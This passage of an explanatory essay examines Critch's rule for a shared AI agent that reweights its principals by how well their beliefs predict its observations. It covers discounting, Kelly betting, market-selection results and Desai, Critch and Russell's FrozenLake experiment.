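*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) gives the general condition. If Alice's beliefs are true, the ratio of Bob's weight to hers settles at a positive number exactly when Alice rules out every event that Bob rules out. Bob's forecasts then also converge to hers, by a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The condition includes events that involve the whole infinite series of cakes, so owners who stick to 60% and 40% fail it. Both consider every finite series possible, but Alice is certain that the long-run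 share of red cakes will be 60%, and Bob is certain that it won't be.

Bob can meet the condition by allowing that Alice may be right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a mixture of models is enough if it includes the true one. Suppose Bob gives 99% to his own model of the cakes and 1% to Alice's. He then gives every possible history at least 1% of the probability that she gives it. With equal starting weights, the odds against him can never exceed 100 to 1, so his weight never falls below about 0.01. If his own model is right, the doubt lowers the log-probability he gives the history by at most about 0.01 nats over the robot's whole life.

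### Events that a principal thought impossible

A principal who rules out something that then happens loses all weight for good, because the log odds change by an infinite amount, as in the blue cake example. In Desai and colleagues' test, a single failed move ended the influence of a principal who believed moves never fail.

A principal who gives an event zero probability permanently loses her weight if it happens, but giving it even a small probability lets her recover. Suppose a bakery sometimes makes blue cakes. Bob gives blue a probability of 10%, and Alice gives it one in a thousand. A blue cake then divides Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 100, a loss of 4.6 nats. If she otherwise gains 0.081 nats a day, she recovers in about 57 days. If she had given blue only one in a million, she would need about 142 days.

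If she reserves a probability of one in a thousand for surprises, she has to scale down all her other forecasts by 0.1%, which lowers her log score by about 0.001 nats per cake. This protects her from losing all her weight to a single surprise, but her weight can still drift towards zero if she keeps predicting badly. To guarantee a permanent minimum, she must also give some probability to Bob's whole model, as Bob did with hers.

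### When observations depend on actions

The robot's choices affect what it sees, and so how quickly the weights move. Suppose Alice thinks the tumble dryer has a 60% chance of finishing a load within an hour, and Bob thinks 40%. They agree about everything the robot will observe when it dries a load on the line. If Alice is right, each dryer load adds 0.081 nats on average to the log odds in her favor, and each load on the line adds nothing. A robot that uses the dryer every fifth day needs about 280 days to reach odds of 99 to 1, and one that never uses it leaves the weights unchanged.

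In general, each action has its own drift, and the long-run drift is their average, weighted by how often the robot takes each action. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) weights the Kullback-Leibler divergence the same way to work out where an agent's beliefs end up.

If both owners are wrong, the robot's actions can determine who wins. Suppose Alice predicts the dryer better and wants the robot to use it, while Bob predicts the line better and wants the robot to use that. The robot then uses the method preferred by whoever gets ahead early more often, and the new observations increase that owner's lead. If instead each owner predicts the other's preferred method better, any lead tends to shrink. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) points out that when an agent's model is wrong, its beliefs can depend on its own actions even if it keeps experimenting.

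The robot may also make an extra effort to settle the disagreement. With the original cake and beliefs of 90% and 10%, each owner expects 27 if the robot looks at the colour before dividing the cake, and 20 if it divides the cake without looking. Each would therefore give up nearly 7 units of utility to have the robot look, although neither cares what colour the cake is.

### Principals with different patience

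Relative weights may also have to change when the principals agree on the facts but discount future rewards differently. A principal with a *discount factor* of 0.9 values a reward one step away at 90% of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away at 81%. A principal with a factor of 0.5 is much less patient.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates the problem with someone who wants both to play and to work. Each day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and each day of work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

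| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the agent resets the weights to equal each day, it faces the same table each time and plays every day, which is the worst plan.

To avoid this, the agent must multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor after every step. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works. The log odds between the two weights shift towards work by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 nats, each day. The odds reach 99 to 1 in about eight days. For two states with yearly discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, reaching 99 to 1 takes about 148 years.

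In Critch's rule, each utility function covers the whole history and can already include the discounting, so the running weights move only with the principals' predictions. The second drift appears when the agent instead calculates each principal's remaining rewards as that principal values them now. At step $i$, the log odds on those values are

$$\ln\frac{w^1}{w^2} + (i-1)\ln\frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_2} + \sum_{k=1}^{i}\ln\frac{\mathbb{P}^1(o_k \mid o_{<k}, \mathrm{do}(a_{<k}))}{\mathbb{P}^2(o_k \mid o_{<k}, \mathrm{do}(a_{<k}))},$$

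where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the discount factors. If Alice's factor is 0.90 and Bob's is 0.95, her impatience costs her 0.054 nats a day. If she is also right about the cakes, with beliefs of 60% against 40%, she gains 0.081 and comes out 0.027 ahead.

Both principals can calculate the drift from discounting in advance. The impatient principal gets more early on, and the patient one gets more later. Because this drift involves no bet, neither has to be mistaken for the other to gain.

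Pitis also proved that no fixed set of weights can, in general, combine the preferences of principals with different discount factors. The theorem assumes that the group satisfies Pareto indifference and the usual axioms for lotteries, and that its preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow. If the group's reward depends only on the present state and action, these conditions force its discount factor to equal every member's, which is impossible when the members' factors differ. A reward that also depends on the past avoids this problem, and one extra number per principal is enough to track that dependence. Pitis assumed that everyone uses the same probabilities, and suggested trying to unify the principals' beliefs because the rule of Desai and colleagues gives socially worse results when the agent knows more than the principals do.

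Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, worked out what the best plans look like when an agent maximises the sum of its principals' discounted rewards. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each $3 million a year. If they renovate, each loses $1 million that year instead of earning $3 million, then earns $6 million every year after. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice wants to renovate at once and Bob never wants to.

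| Years before renovating | Value to Alice ($ million) | Value to Bob ($ million) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait two years. In any year, renovating now instead of a year later gains Alice $0.67 million and costs Bob $1.67 million, as each values money in that year. The agent should therefore renovate once Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. Her relative weight starts at 1 and doubles every year, so it is 2 after one year and 4 after two.

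An agent that cannot count the years does worse, reaching a sum of about 13.67 by renovating with a probability of 1/4 each year. (The paper gives 1/4 as the probability of waiting, but the sum is correct only if 1/4 is the probability of renovating.) Bahmani and colleagues proved that the agent needs no memory beyond a counter, and that after enough steps it follows the most patient principal, using the others' preferences only to break ties. They also found an efficient way to compute the best plan, provided that no two discount factors are extremely close.

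Pitis doubted that weights set by an earlier generation should bind people forever, and proposed *historical discounting*, which pulls the weights part of the way back towards their current starting values at every step. In one example, the agent at first prefers to play every day, but gradually comes to prefer playing once every ten days. With no pull, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's preferences. With a pull of 10% per step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) likewise suggests that some societies may not want an allocation from ten years ago to affect today's decisions, and lists differing time preferences among the problems that still need a richer theory.

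## How the rule resembles betting on future observations

When the running weights move because one principal predicted better than another, the agent is in effect settling a bet between them. Critch and Russell illustrate this with a piece of trivia. Suppose Alice and Bob bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, and their lodger Carol holds the money. The answer affects none of their plans, but it matters to Carol because it determines whom she pays. The robot is in Carol's position when it divides the cake, so it has to take account of a colour that doesn't matter to its owners.

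### Betting until nobody wants to bet more

Critch gives a larger example, in which Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice can ask for more priority if they appear and offer Bob more if they don't. With equal starting weights, the rule gives Alice a running weight of 0.82 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. Each gives up influence mainly in the case they consider unlikely.

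A Pareto-optimal policy already includes every bet of this kind that both principals would accept and the agent could carry out. If such a bet were missing, adding it would raise both principals' expected utilities, so the policy would not be Pareto-optimal.

The stakes therefore extend beyond what the principals disagree about. Suppose the robot also has to dry the laundry on the day of the cake. The weather is certain to be dry, but the line has room for only one person's clothes. If an engineer lets the colour decide who gets the cake but keeps equal weights for the laundry, the robot puts everything in the dryer, which is worth 6 to each owner. Line drying is worth 10 to the person whose clothes are hung. If the robot hangs Alice's clothes after a red cake and Bob's after a green one, each is 90% sure of getting the line and expects 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both would rather add the laundry to the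 bet, and the rule does so because it applies the same running weights to everything the robot decides.

After that, neither owner wants to bet more. Alice already gets everything if the cake is red, so she could change the terms only by betting against her own belief. If she traded half of a red cake for half of a green one, she would expect to lose 0.9 × 10 = 9 and gain 0.1 × 20 = 2.

### What sets the size of the bet

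With beliefs of 60% and 40%, the robot gives Alice the whole cake only once red leads by two. A second half-cake raises Alice's utility by 10, while losing his only half lowers Bob's by 20. The robot therefore gives her Bob's half only when the odds in her favour exceed 2 to 1, which means her running weight is above 2/3.

Now suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere. Let $W$ be Alice's running weight and $x$ her share. If each owner's utility is the logarithm of their share, the robot maximises

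$$W\ln x + (1-W)\ln(1-x).$$

With logarithmic utility, moving a tiny amount from one owner to the other at the best division gains nothing, so $W/x = (1-W)/(1-x)$, and therefore $x = W$. Each owner's share equals their running weight. If utility is instead proportional to the share, the robot maximises $Wx + (1-W)(1-x)$ and gives everything to the owner with the larger weight, however small the difference.

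Economists often use a family of utility functions, $x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, that includes both cases. The number $\gamma$ measures aversion to risk. It is 0 for linear utility, and the logarithm takes the place of the formula at $\gamma = 1$. For positive $\gamma$, the best cut satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{W}{1-W}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The table shows Alice's share after one red cake, with equal starting weights.

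| Aversion to risk, $\gamma$ | Beliefs of 60% and 40% | Beliefs of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% |
| 4 | 53% | 63% |

The running weights are the same in every row, but the robot uses them differently. If owners dislike large swings in what they receive, their utility functions already make the robot cautious, so they don't need a gentler rule for the weights.

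### Kelly betting

With logarithmic utility, the owners' shares of the cake change exactly as the wealth of gamblers does under the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for how much to stake. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, describe it for a gambler who can win $b$ dollars for every dollar risked on an event to which she gives probability $p$. She should stake the fraction

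$$f = \frac{bp - (1-p)}{b}$$

of her wealth. At even odds, with $p = 0.6$, that is 20%. Staking everything would maximise her expected money, but she would lose it all at the first failure. The Kelly fraction maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, and with it her long-run rate of growth.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have $50 and bet against each other on the colour of the cake. If Alice thinks red is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 10% likely, their stakes match at even odds, with each staking 80% of their money, or $40. If the cake is red, Alice ends up with $90 and Bob with $10. If their beliefs are instead 60% and 40%, they stake $10 each, and a red cake leaves Alice with $60 and Bob with $40. In both cases, the money divides in the same proportions as the running weights.

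Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with any number of Kelly bettors, the market price of a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. If the event happens, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by that bettor's probability and divided by the price. The running weights change in the same way, with weight in place of wealth and the mixture POMDP's probability for the observation in place of the price.

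In one simulation, 100 bettors started with equal wealth and fixed beliefs about an event's probability, scattered between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth peaked among bettors who put its probability near two-thirds, and the distribution of wealth matched the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give someone who had started with no opinion. The price tracked the observed frequency even though no bettor's beliefs changed, because money moved to those who had predicted well.

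Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a guarantee that holds for every series of events, even one chosen by an adversary. A forecast's score is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened, and a lower total is better. The market's total exceeds the best bettor's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that bettor's starting share of the wealth, because a larger gap would require the bettor to own more than all the money in the market. For two principals with equal starting weights, the mixture's total therefore exceeds the better principal's by at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, over the agent's whole life.

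Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, such as half, because full Kelly betting makes their wealth swing widely. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with a belief moved part of the way towards the market price. If Alice believes 90% and the price is 50 cents, half-Kelly betting means betting as if she believed 70%. An engineer could make the running weights change more slowly in the same way. But Alice and Bob have already taken each other's opinions into account and still believe 90% and 10%, so the slower robot would not make a bet that both want.

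### Paying to find out who was right

People who have bet on Michael Jackson's birth year have a reason to look it up. The agent likewise has a reason to make observations that settle its principals' disagreements. That is why Alice and Bob would each give up nearly 7 units of utility to have the robot see the original cake before dividing it. In the mixture POMDP, the cake's colour is evidence about the hidden coin, and the coin determines whose utility counts. An ordinary planning method will therefore have the agent look for such evidence without special instruction.

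An observation is worth something only if it could change what the robot does. With beliefs of 60% and 40%, a single observation is worth nothing, because the robot splits the cake whatever the colour. But suppose the robot can check several cakes from the same bakery before it divides one.

| Cakes checked | Each owner's expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 20.00 |
| 2 | 20.40 |
| 3 | 20.88 |
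| 4 | 21.17 |

With two checks, for example, Alice gives probability 0.36 to two red cakes, 0.48 to one of each colour and 0.16 to two green ones. Her expected utility is therefore 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4. As the number of checks grows, each owner's expected utility approaches 30, the utility of a whole cake, because each is certain that enough evidence would prove them right.

If the robot can cut the cake anywhere and utility is logarithmic, even a slight disagreement makes looking worthwhile. Without a look, each owner gets half. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, a look raises Alice's expected utility by

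$$0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.37.$$

Bob's rises by the same amount. Both would therefore let the robot destroy up to 31% of the cake if that were the only way to learn its colour. If their beliefs were 60% and 40%, they would accept a loss of up to 2%.

An outsider may find this wasteful, since cake is lost and the owners cannot both win. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. A powerful AI system shared by two states might run expensive tests mainly to settle which state had been right.

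### Wilson's syndicates

Economists had worked on closely related results for half a century, though Critch thought his was new. Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied groups that must make a common decision under uncertainty and then share the payoff, and whose members may differ in their risk tolerance and their probabilities. He asked when a single "surrogate" utility function and a single surrogate probability could describe such a group, and thought the answer might help in writing company charters and delegating decisions to managers. A year earlier, Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, had solved a special case with sequential decisions, in which the group acted like one person whose probabilities and attitude to risk combined those of the members.

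The cake shows how this can happen despite the impossibility theorems. Suppose the robot also chooses the recipe, and the size of the cake, $z(o)$, depends on its colour $o$. With logarithmic utility and the best division for each colour, the weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities is

$$\sum_o m(o)\ln z(o) + \text{constant},$$

where $m(o)$ is the average of their probabilities, weighted by the starting weights. To choose a recipe, the robot can therefore act for a single imaginary owner who thinks red and green equally likely. Pooling the beliefs failed as a way to decide who gets the cake. Here it is the correct way to decide how large a cake to bake, as long as the robot then divides the cake according to the bet.

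Wilson's main result concerned linear contracts, under which each member's payment rises in a straight line with the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected it in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that when beliefs differ, such contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate.

### Who survives in a market

Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that markets don't always move money from bad predictors to good ones, although economists have long argued that they do. If all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with everything, and if nobody does so, the winners may not be the best predictors. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and found that, among those who discount the future equally, the accurate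 predictors drive out the rest.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to every Pareto-optimal way of sharing consumption. Only traders' beliefs and discount factors determine whether they survive or end up with nothing. A related draft, *The Market Organism* (2006), states the condition behind this. After every history $h$ at time $t$, each trader $j$ must satisfy

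$$\lambda_j\,\beta_j^t\,\mathbb{P}^j(h)\,u_j'(c_j) = \eta(h).$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the trader's welfare weight, $\beta_j$ is the discount factor, $\mathbb{P}^j(h)$ is the probability the trader assigned to the history, and $u_j'(c_j)$ is the trader's marginal utility of consumption. The right side is the same for every trader.

Critch's rule leads to the same equation when the agent divides something that it can cut into any proportions. For a daily cake with discounted utilities, the robot chooses shares $x_j$ to maximise

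$$\sum_j w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(h)\,\beta_j^t\,u_j(x_j).$$

At the best division, moving a small amount from one owner to another doesn't increase the weighted sum, so $w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(h)\,\beta_j^t\,u_j'(x_j)$ must be equal for all owners. The starting weights $w^j$ are the welfare weights. In a market, nobody has to maximise the sum, because trade at market prices leads to the same kind of allocation. Critch's rule also covers choices that don't divide anything, such as which of two treaties to sign.

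The equation also shows why attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. If a trader thought the history far less likely than a rival did, her marginal utility must be far higher than the rival's, so she consumes very little. Risk aversion only delays this. With $\gamma = 4$, Bob still gets 24% of each cake when the odds against him are 99 to 1, but his share falls to 1% when they reach 100 million to 1. Blume and Easley find that if two traders with different beliefs are equally fit, taking accuracy and patience together, neither wins for good. Each repeatedly goes from having nearly everything to having almost nothing and back.

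A principal can lose almost all his weight even while he is learning the truth. Suppose Alice knows that each cake has a 60% chance of being red, while Bob starts by treating every frequency as equally likely. After 100 cakes, 60 of them red, Bob's forecast is 59.8%, but Alice's weight has grown about 8-fold relative to his. After 10,000 cakes, 6,000 of them red, it has grown about 81-fold. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) proves the general result for traders who maximise the growth of their wealth. If a trader learns from a continuous range of possibilities, as Bob does, his share of the wealth tends to zero when he competes with someone who knows the truth or who began with a finite list that included it.

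They also show that the advantage of Bayesian learning is fragile. A Bayesian whose list of hypotheses omits the true one, or who makes tiny random errors in balancing old beliefs against new data, vanishes in competition with a cruder learner that makes no assumptions about the process. A robot that made such errors in updating its principals' weights might never settle on the better predictor.

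### Missing markets and lucky traders

Blume and Easley's result can fail in *incomplete markets*, where traders cannot bet on every event separately. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, explain that an accurate trader gains at another's expense only if the two can bet on the event they disagree about. Suppose the only ticket for sale pays out if it rains or snows. If Alice and Bob agree on the chance of a payout but disagree about whether rain or snow is more likely, they have no reason to bet against each other, so neither loses money by being wrong. Coury and Sciubba prove that a trader who is both mistaken and impatient can survive in such a market and keep affecting its prices.

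For a shared agent, the missing markets are those for bets on events it cannot observe. The robot that cannot detect worn elastic never settles the couple's disagreement about what the dryer does to elastic, however wrong one of them may be. A bet also has no effect if the agent has no way to treat the principals differently according to the result.

Large numbers of traders create another exception. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, describes an urn that starts with one red ball and one white one. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see what is in the urn, so they always know the right probability. Each unskilled trader believes in one fixed probability of red, and together their beliefs cover everything between 0 and 1. All the unskilled traders are wrong, yet if everyone's $\gamma$ is below 1, the skilled group ends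 up with nothing and the wealth goes to the unskilled traders whose probability matches the frequency of red that the urn settles on. Prices still become accurate, because the unskilled beliefs average out to the correct probability.

Suppose an agent has 100 skilled principals, each with a running weight of 0.005, and ten lucky ones, each with 0.05, so that each group has half the total weight. With $\gamma = 0.5$, shares of a cake are proportional to the squares of the weights, and the lucky ten get 91% of it. With logarithmic utility, each group would get half. Massari's result requires a continuous range of beliefs for the luck to last forever. With finitely many kinds of trader, the chance that an unskilled one keeps pace indefinitely is zero, so two owners or nine founding states need not expect this outcome.

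### Where the likeness ends

*Complete Class*, a forum post on the foundations of decision theory, points out that the parties in Critch's framework bet their votes rather than money, and calls this "perhaps, rather harsh" as a form of government. A gambler can earn back lost money at work, but a principal who loses weight has less say in everything the agent does from then on, and can regain weight only by predicting better than the others.

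The stakes are also limited to what the agent controls. If the robot only divides cakes, Bob can lose only cake, and he and Alice may still want to bet money on the colour. If they had already bet money until neither wanted to bet more, and could buy and sell cake from each other, the robot would have no bet left to settle. But two states are unlikely to find a market that could take bets as large as their stakes in a powerful AI system.

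A Kelly bettor decides each time whether to bet, and can stay out if she suspects that the other side knows something she doesn't. A principal, by contrast, accepts every bet when the agent starts. Bob cannot withdraw from tomorrow's bet after hearing a forecast, because the robot uses the beliefs he had at the beginning, updated only on what the robot observes. Those beliefs assign a probability to every reading of every sensor, including readings that he and Alice never discussed. He could lose most of his influence because of readings from a humidity gauge he had forgotten about.

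## The agent built and tested in a grid world

Desai, Critch and Russell wrote a program that follows the rule and had it cross a simulated frozen lake. Their 2018 experiment appears to be the only published test of an agent whose weights depend on how well its principals' beliefs predict what it observes.

### The frozen lake

Desai and colleagues modified FrozenLake, a small grid world from OpenAI Gym's collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. The agent moves one cell north, south, east or west at a time and always sees which cell it is in. The grid has two goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that a move fails with probability 0.2 and takes the agent to a neighbouring cell it did not choose.

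In the mixture POMDP, the hidden coin determines both whether the ice is slippery and which goal counts. The result of the coin toss is the only thing the agent doesn't know, and it learns something about it from every move. A successful move has probability 1 under Principal 1's beliefs and 0.8 under Principal 2's, so it multiplies the odds in Principal 1's favour by 1.25. A failed move has probability zero under Principal 1's beliefs, so it reduces her weight to zero. If she is right, her weight rises slowly, and the odds take 21 moves to go from equal to 99 to 1. If Principal 2 is right, the first failure comes on average at the fifth move.

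### Point-based value iteration

The agent needs a policy that covers every cell and every running weight it might have there. Desai and colleagues computed one with *point-based value iteration*, which its inventors describe in detail in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011).

In this method, a *belief* is a list of probabilities for the hidden states. Any plan has some expected utility in each hidden state, and the list of these utilities is the plan's *alpha vector*. Once the robot has seen the cake, for example, the only hidden state is the result of the coin toss between Alice and Bob. Its three actions then have the vectors (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). If Alice's running weight is $W$, they are worth $30W$, 20 and $30(1-W)$, and the robot takes the best. In general, the value of a belief $b$ is

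$$V(b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha(s),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of vectors the planner has kept.

An exact planner builds long plans out of shorter ones and soon has too many. With four actions and two possible observations, 4 one-step plans become 64 two-step plans, 16,384 three-step plans and more than a billion four-step plans. Some are never the best choice, but finding and removing them is itself slow. Point-based value iteration keeps only the plans that are best at a limited number of beliefs:

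1. Choose a few belief points, usually starting with the agent's initial belief, and a deliberately low first estimate of $V$.
2. For each action $a$, each observation $o$ that might follow and each vector $\alpha$ kept so far, work out what the vector is worth one step earlier: $\alpha^{a,o}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\Omega(o \mid s')\,\alpha(s')$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.
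3. At each belief point, take each action in turn. For each observation, pick the vector from step 2 that scores highest at that point. Add up the chosen vectors and the action's immediate reward.
4. Keep the best total at that point, labelled with its action, and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the plans are long enough.
6. Simulate one move from the existing belief points, add some of the new beliefs this produces, and return to step 2. Beliefs far from any existing point are the most useful.

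When the agent runs, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule after each observation, then takes the action attached to the highest-scoring vector.

We can follow steps 2 to 4 for a cake the robot has not yet seen. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so the three vectors become (27, 0), (18, 2) and (0, 3) for red, and (3, 0), (2, 18) and (0, 27) for green. At the belief point where Alice's weight is 0.5, the best vectors are (27, 0) for red and (0, 27) for green. They add up to (27, 27), the value of the bet. At a weight of 0.1, the same steps give (18, 29), the value of the policy that splits a red cake and gives Bob a green one. An exact planner would have built all nine policies.

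The shortcut can lower the score at beliefs between or beyond the points. Suppose the planner uses only these two points and Alice's starting weight is 0.03. The best policy always gives Bob the cake and scores 29.1, but the planner has discarded it. The robot instead uses (18, 29), which suits a different pair of starting weights and scores 28.67.

Pineau and colleagues prove that the error is at most

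$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards for one step, and $\delta$ is the greatest distance from any belief the agent could reach to the nearest belief point. More points therefore tighten the guarantee, though it remains a loose one. For a single hidden coin, with points at every 0.02 of Alice's weight, a discount factor of 0.95 and a goal worth 1, the formula allows an error of 8. Desai and colleagues used 331 belief points. Until a move fails, Principal 1's weight depends only on how many moves have succeeded, so the agent can reach few different beliefs and the approximation probably did little harm.

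### One run in each world

In the first run, every move succeeded, as Principal 1 believed it would. The agent first headed towards goal 2, in the top right corner of the grid. At frame 9, after eight successful moves, it turned downwards and went to goal 1 instead.

The likelihood ratio at that point was $1/0.8^8$, or about 6. Principal 1's running weight would have been 0.86 if the starting weights had been equal, and 0.72 if hers had been 0.3. Her weight rose with every move, but the agent changed course only once, when her weight was high enough to make goal 1 the better destination.

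For the second run, Desai and colleagues kept the same policy and made the ice slippery. When the first move failed, Principal 1's weight fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

One run is enough for the first world, where nothing happens by chance, but it is a small sample of the second. On slippery ice, eight moves in a row succeed about 17% of the time. An agent that made eight successful moves on the same route would turn towards goal 1 even though Principal 2 was right, and only a later failure could turn it back. Many runs would have shown how often the agent ends up at the wrong principal's goal.

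### What the losing principal expected

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal still expected at each point along the two routes, since a principal who expects nothing more from the agent may want to end the cooperation. From each point, they simulated the rest of the journey 100 times using that principal's beliefs about the ice, then averaged the rewards.

In the first run, Principal 2 thought the agent had a high chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, when his expectations fell sharply. His weight had been falling since the first move, but he believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing, and a single failure would have given him full control. Even after the agent turned toward goal 1, a failed move could still have given him control, but fewer moves remained in which that could happen.

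In the second run, however, Principal 1's expected reward fell to zero as soon as the first move failed, because she knew the policy and could see that her weight was zero.

The two principals' experiences differ because of the beliefs Desai and colleagues chose for them. Two principals with moderate beliefs, such as failure rates of 10% and 30%, would presumably both lose slowly, but the experiment did not include such a pair.

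### The reviewers' objections

NIPS (2018), the conference now called NeurIPS, published three reviews of the paper. All three reviewers liked the theory, and one called the paper "conceptually genius", but they were less satisfied with the experiment. One wanted tests in several POMDP environments and a more significant application. Another pointed out that the grid had very few states and that the principals' models were not even partially observable. According to the reviews, the authors' reply convinced the first of these reviewers that the example was a POMDP. The hidden coin makes it one, but a household robot would also have to deal with rooms it can't see into.

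Desai and colleagues also wrote both principals' beliefs into the program by hand. One reviewer considered this impractical because people may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another listed planning methods for people who cannot give exact probabilities. Desai and colleagues offered to add references on how to define beliefs in practice, but this does not solve the problem.

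The same reviewer objected to the name "reinforcement learning". A reinforcement learner estimates what to do from the rewards it receives during trials, whereas this agent calculates its policy in advance from models it already has. The authors defended the term by appealing to Bayesian reinforcement learning, but the reviewer was not convinced and thought "Bayesian" was more suitable. The reviewer seems right, because the agent learns the result of the coin toss from its moves and never from a reward.

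The theorem has a proof, so it doesn't depend on these two runs. The runs show that a standard planner can carry out the rule in a case small enough to check by hand. They give little evidence about whether the rule would work with beliefs taken from real people or with models learned from data. Desai and colleagues did not run a fixed-weight agent for comparison.

### What a larger version would need

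A household robot would need a *world model* for each principal, a program that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. Each model has to start from its principal's beliefs and change only as Bayes' rule requires. If an engineer instead trained every model on the same data until it predicted well, the models would agree with one another and no longer represent what the principals believed.

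The robot would then compute the running weights from the probabilities these models gave to its observations, so small errors would add up. If one model understates the logarithm of each probability by 0.01 nats, the error after 1,000 observations is 10 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000. Camera images make this worse because a model that predicts them assigns a probability to every detail. A principal could gain control because her model better predicted the texture of the carpet.

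The robot must also plan for its weights to change. Suppose it updates them correctly but plans as though today's weights will last. With equal weights, it expects to split the cake whatever the colour, so it has no reason to look before cutting and misses the bet that both owners want. To avoid this, the planner has to treat the current weights as part of the state, as Desai and colleagues' planner did.

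In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) consider a set of POMDPs that differ in their transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards. A set like this could come from experts who disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. They add a hidden variable for which POMDP is the true one, much as Critch added his coin, but they use no starting weights. Instead, their planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the POMDPs.

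For Alice and Bob's cake, that policy is the bet, since it is worth 27 to each owner and no policy gives both of them more. In general, a policy that is best in this sense also maximises the weighted sum for some pair of starting weights. Bovy and colleagues' method could therefore plan for a shared agent whose principals wanted the worse-off one to do as well as possible, if they agreed on their utility scales. Bovy and colleagues also warn that the experts' rewards must be on the same scale.

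*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster exact method. It took about 13 minutes to plan five steps in a problem with 574 states and 35 possible environments, which the earlier method had failed to solve within an hour. The number of steps affected the running time most, and the longest plans it completed had seven steps. Approximate methods can handle larger problems. Pineau and colleagues used them on problems with about 1,000 states, and noted that robots could already update beliefs over a million states in real time. Keeping track of the weights therefore takes much less computation than planning with them.

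An engineer could also train the agent by reinforcement learning, using trial and error in simulation. At the start of each practice run, the simulator would toss the weighted coin to select a principal. It would then use that principal's world model and reward the agent according to that principal's utility function. The agent would see only its observations and past actions. Its average reward would be the weighted sum in Critch's theorem, so an agent that learned to maximise it would follow the rule without anyone programming the running weights.

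### Later systems

Critch told Filan in December 2020 that individual researchers from several groups had shown interest, but there had been no "flurry of follow up work". No system since then appears to change its principals' weights according to their predictions.

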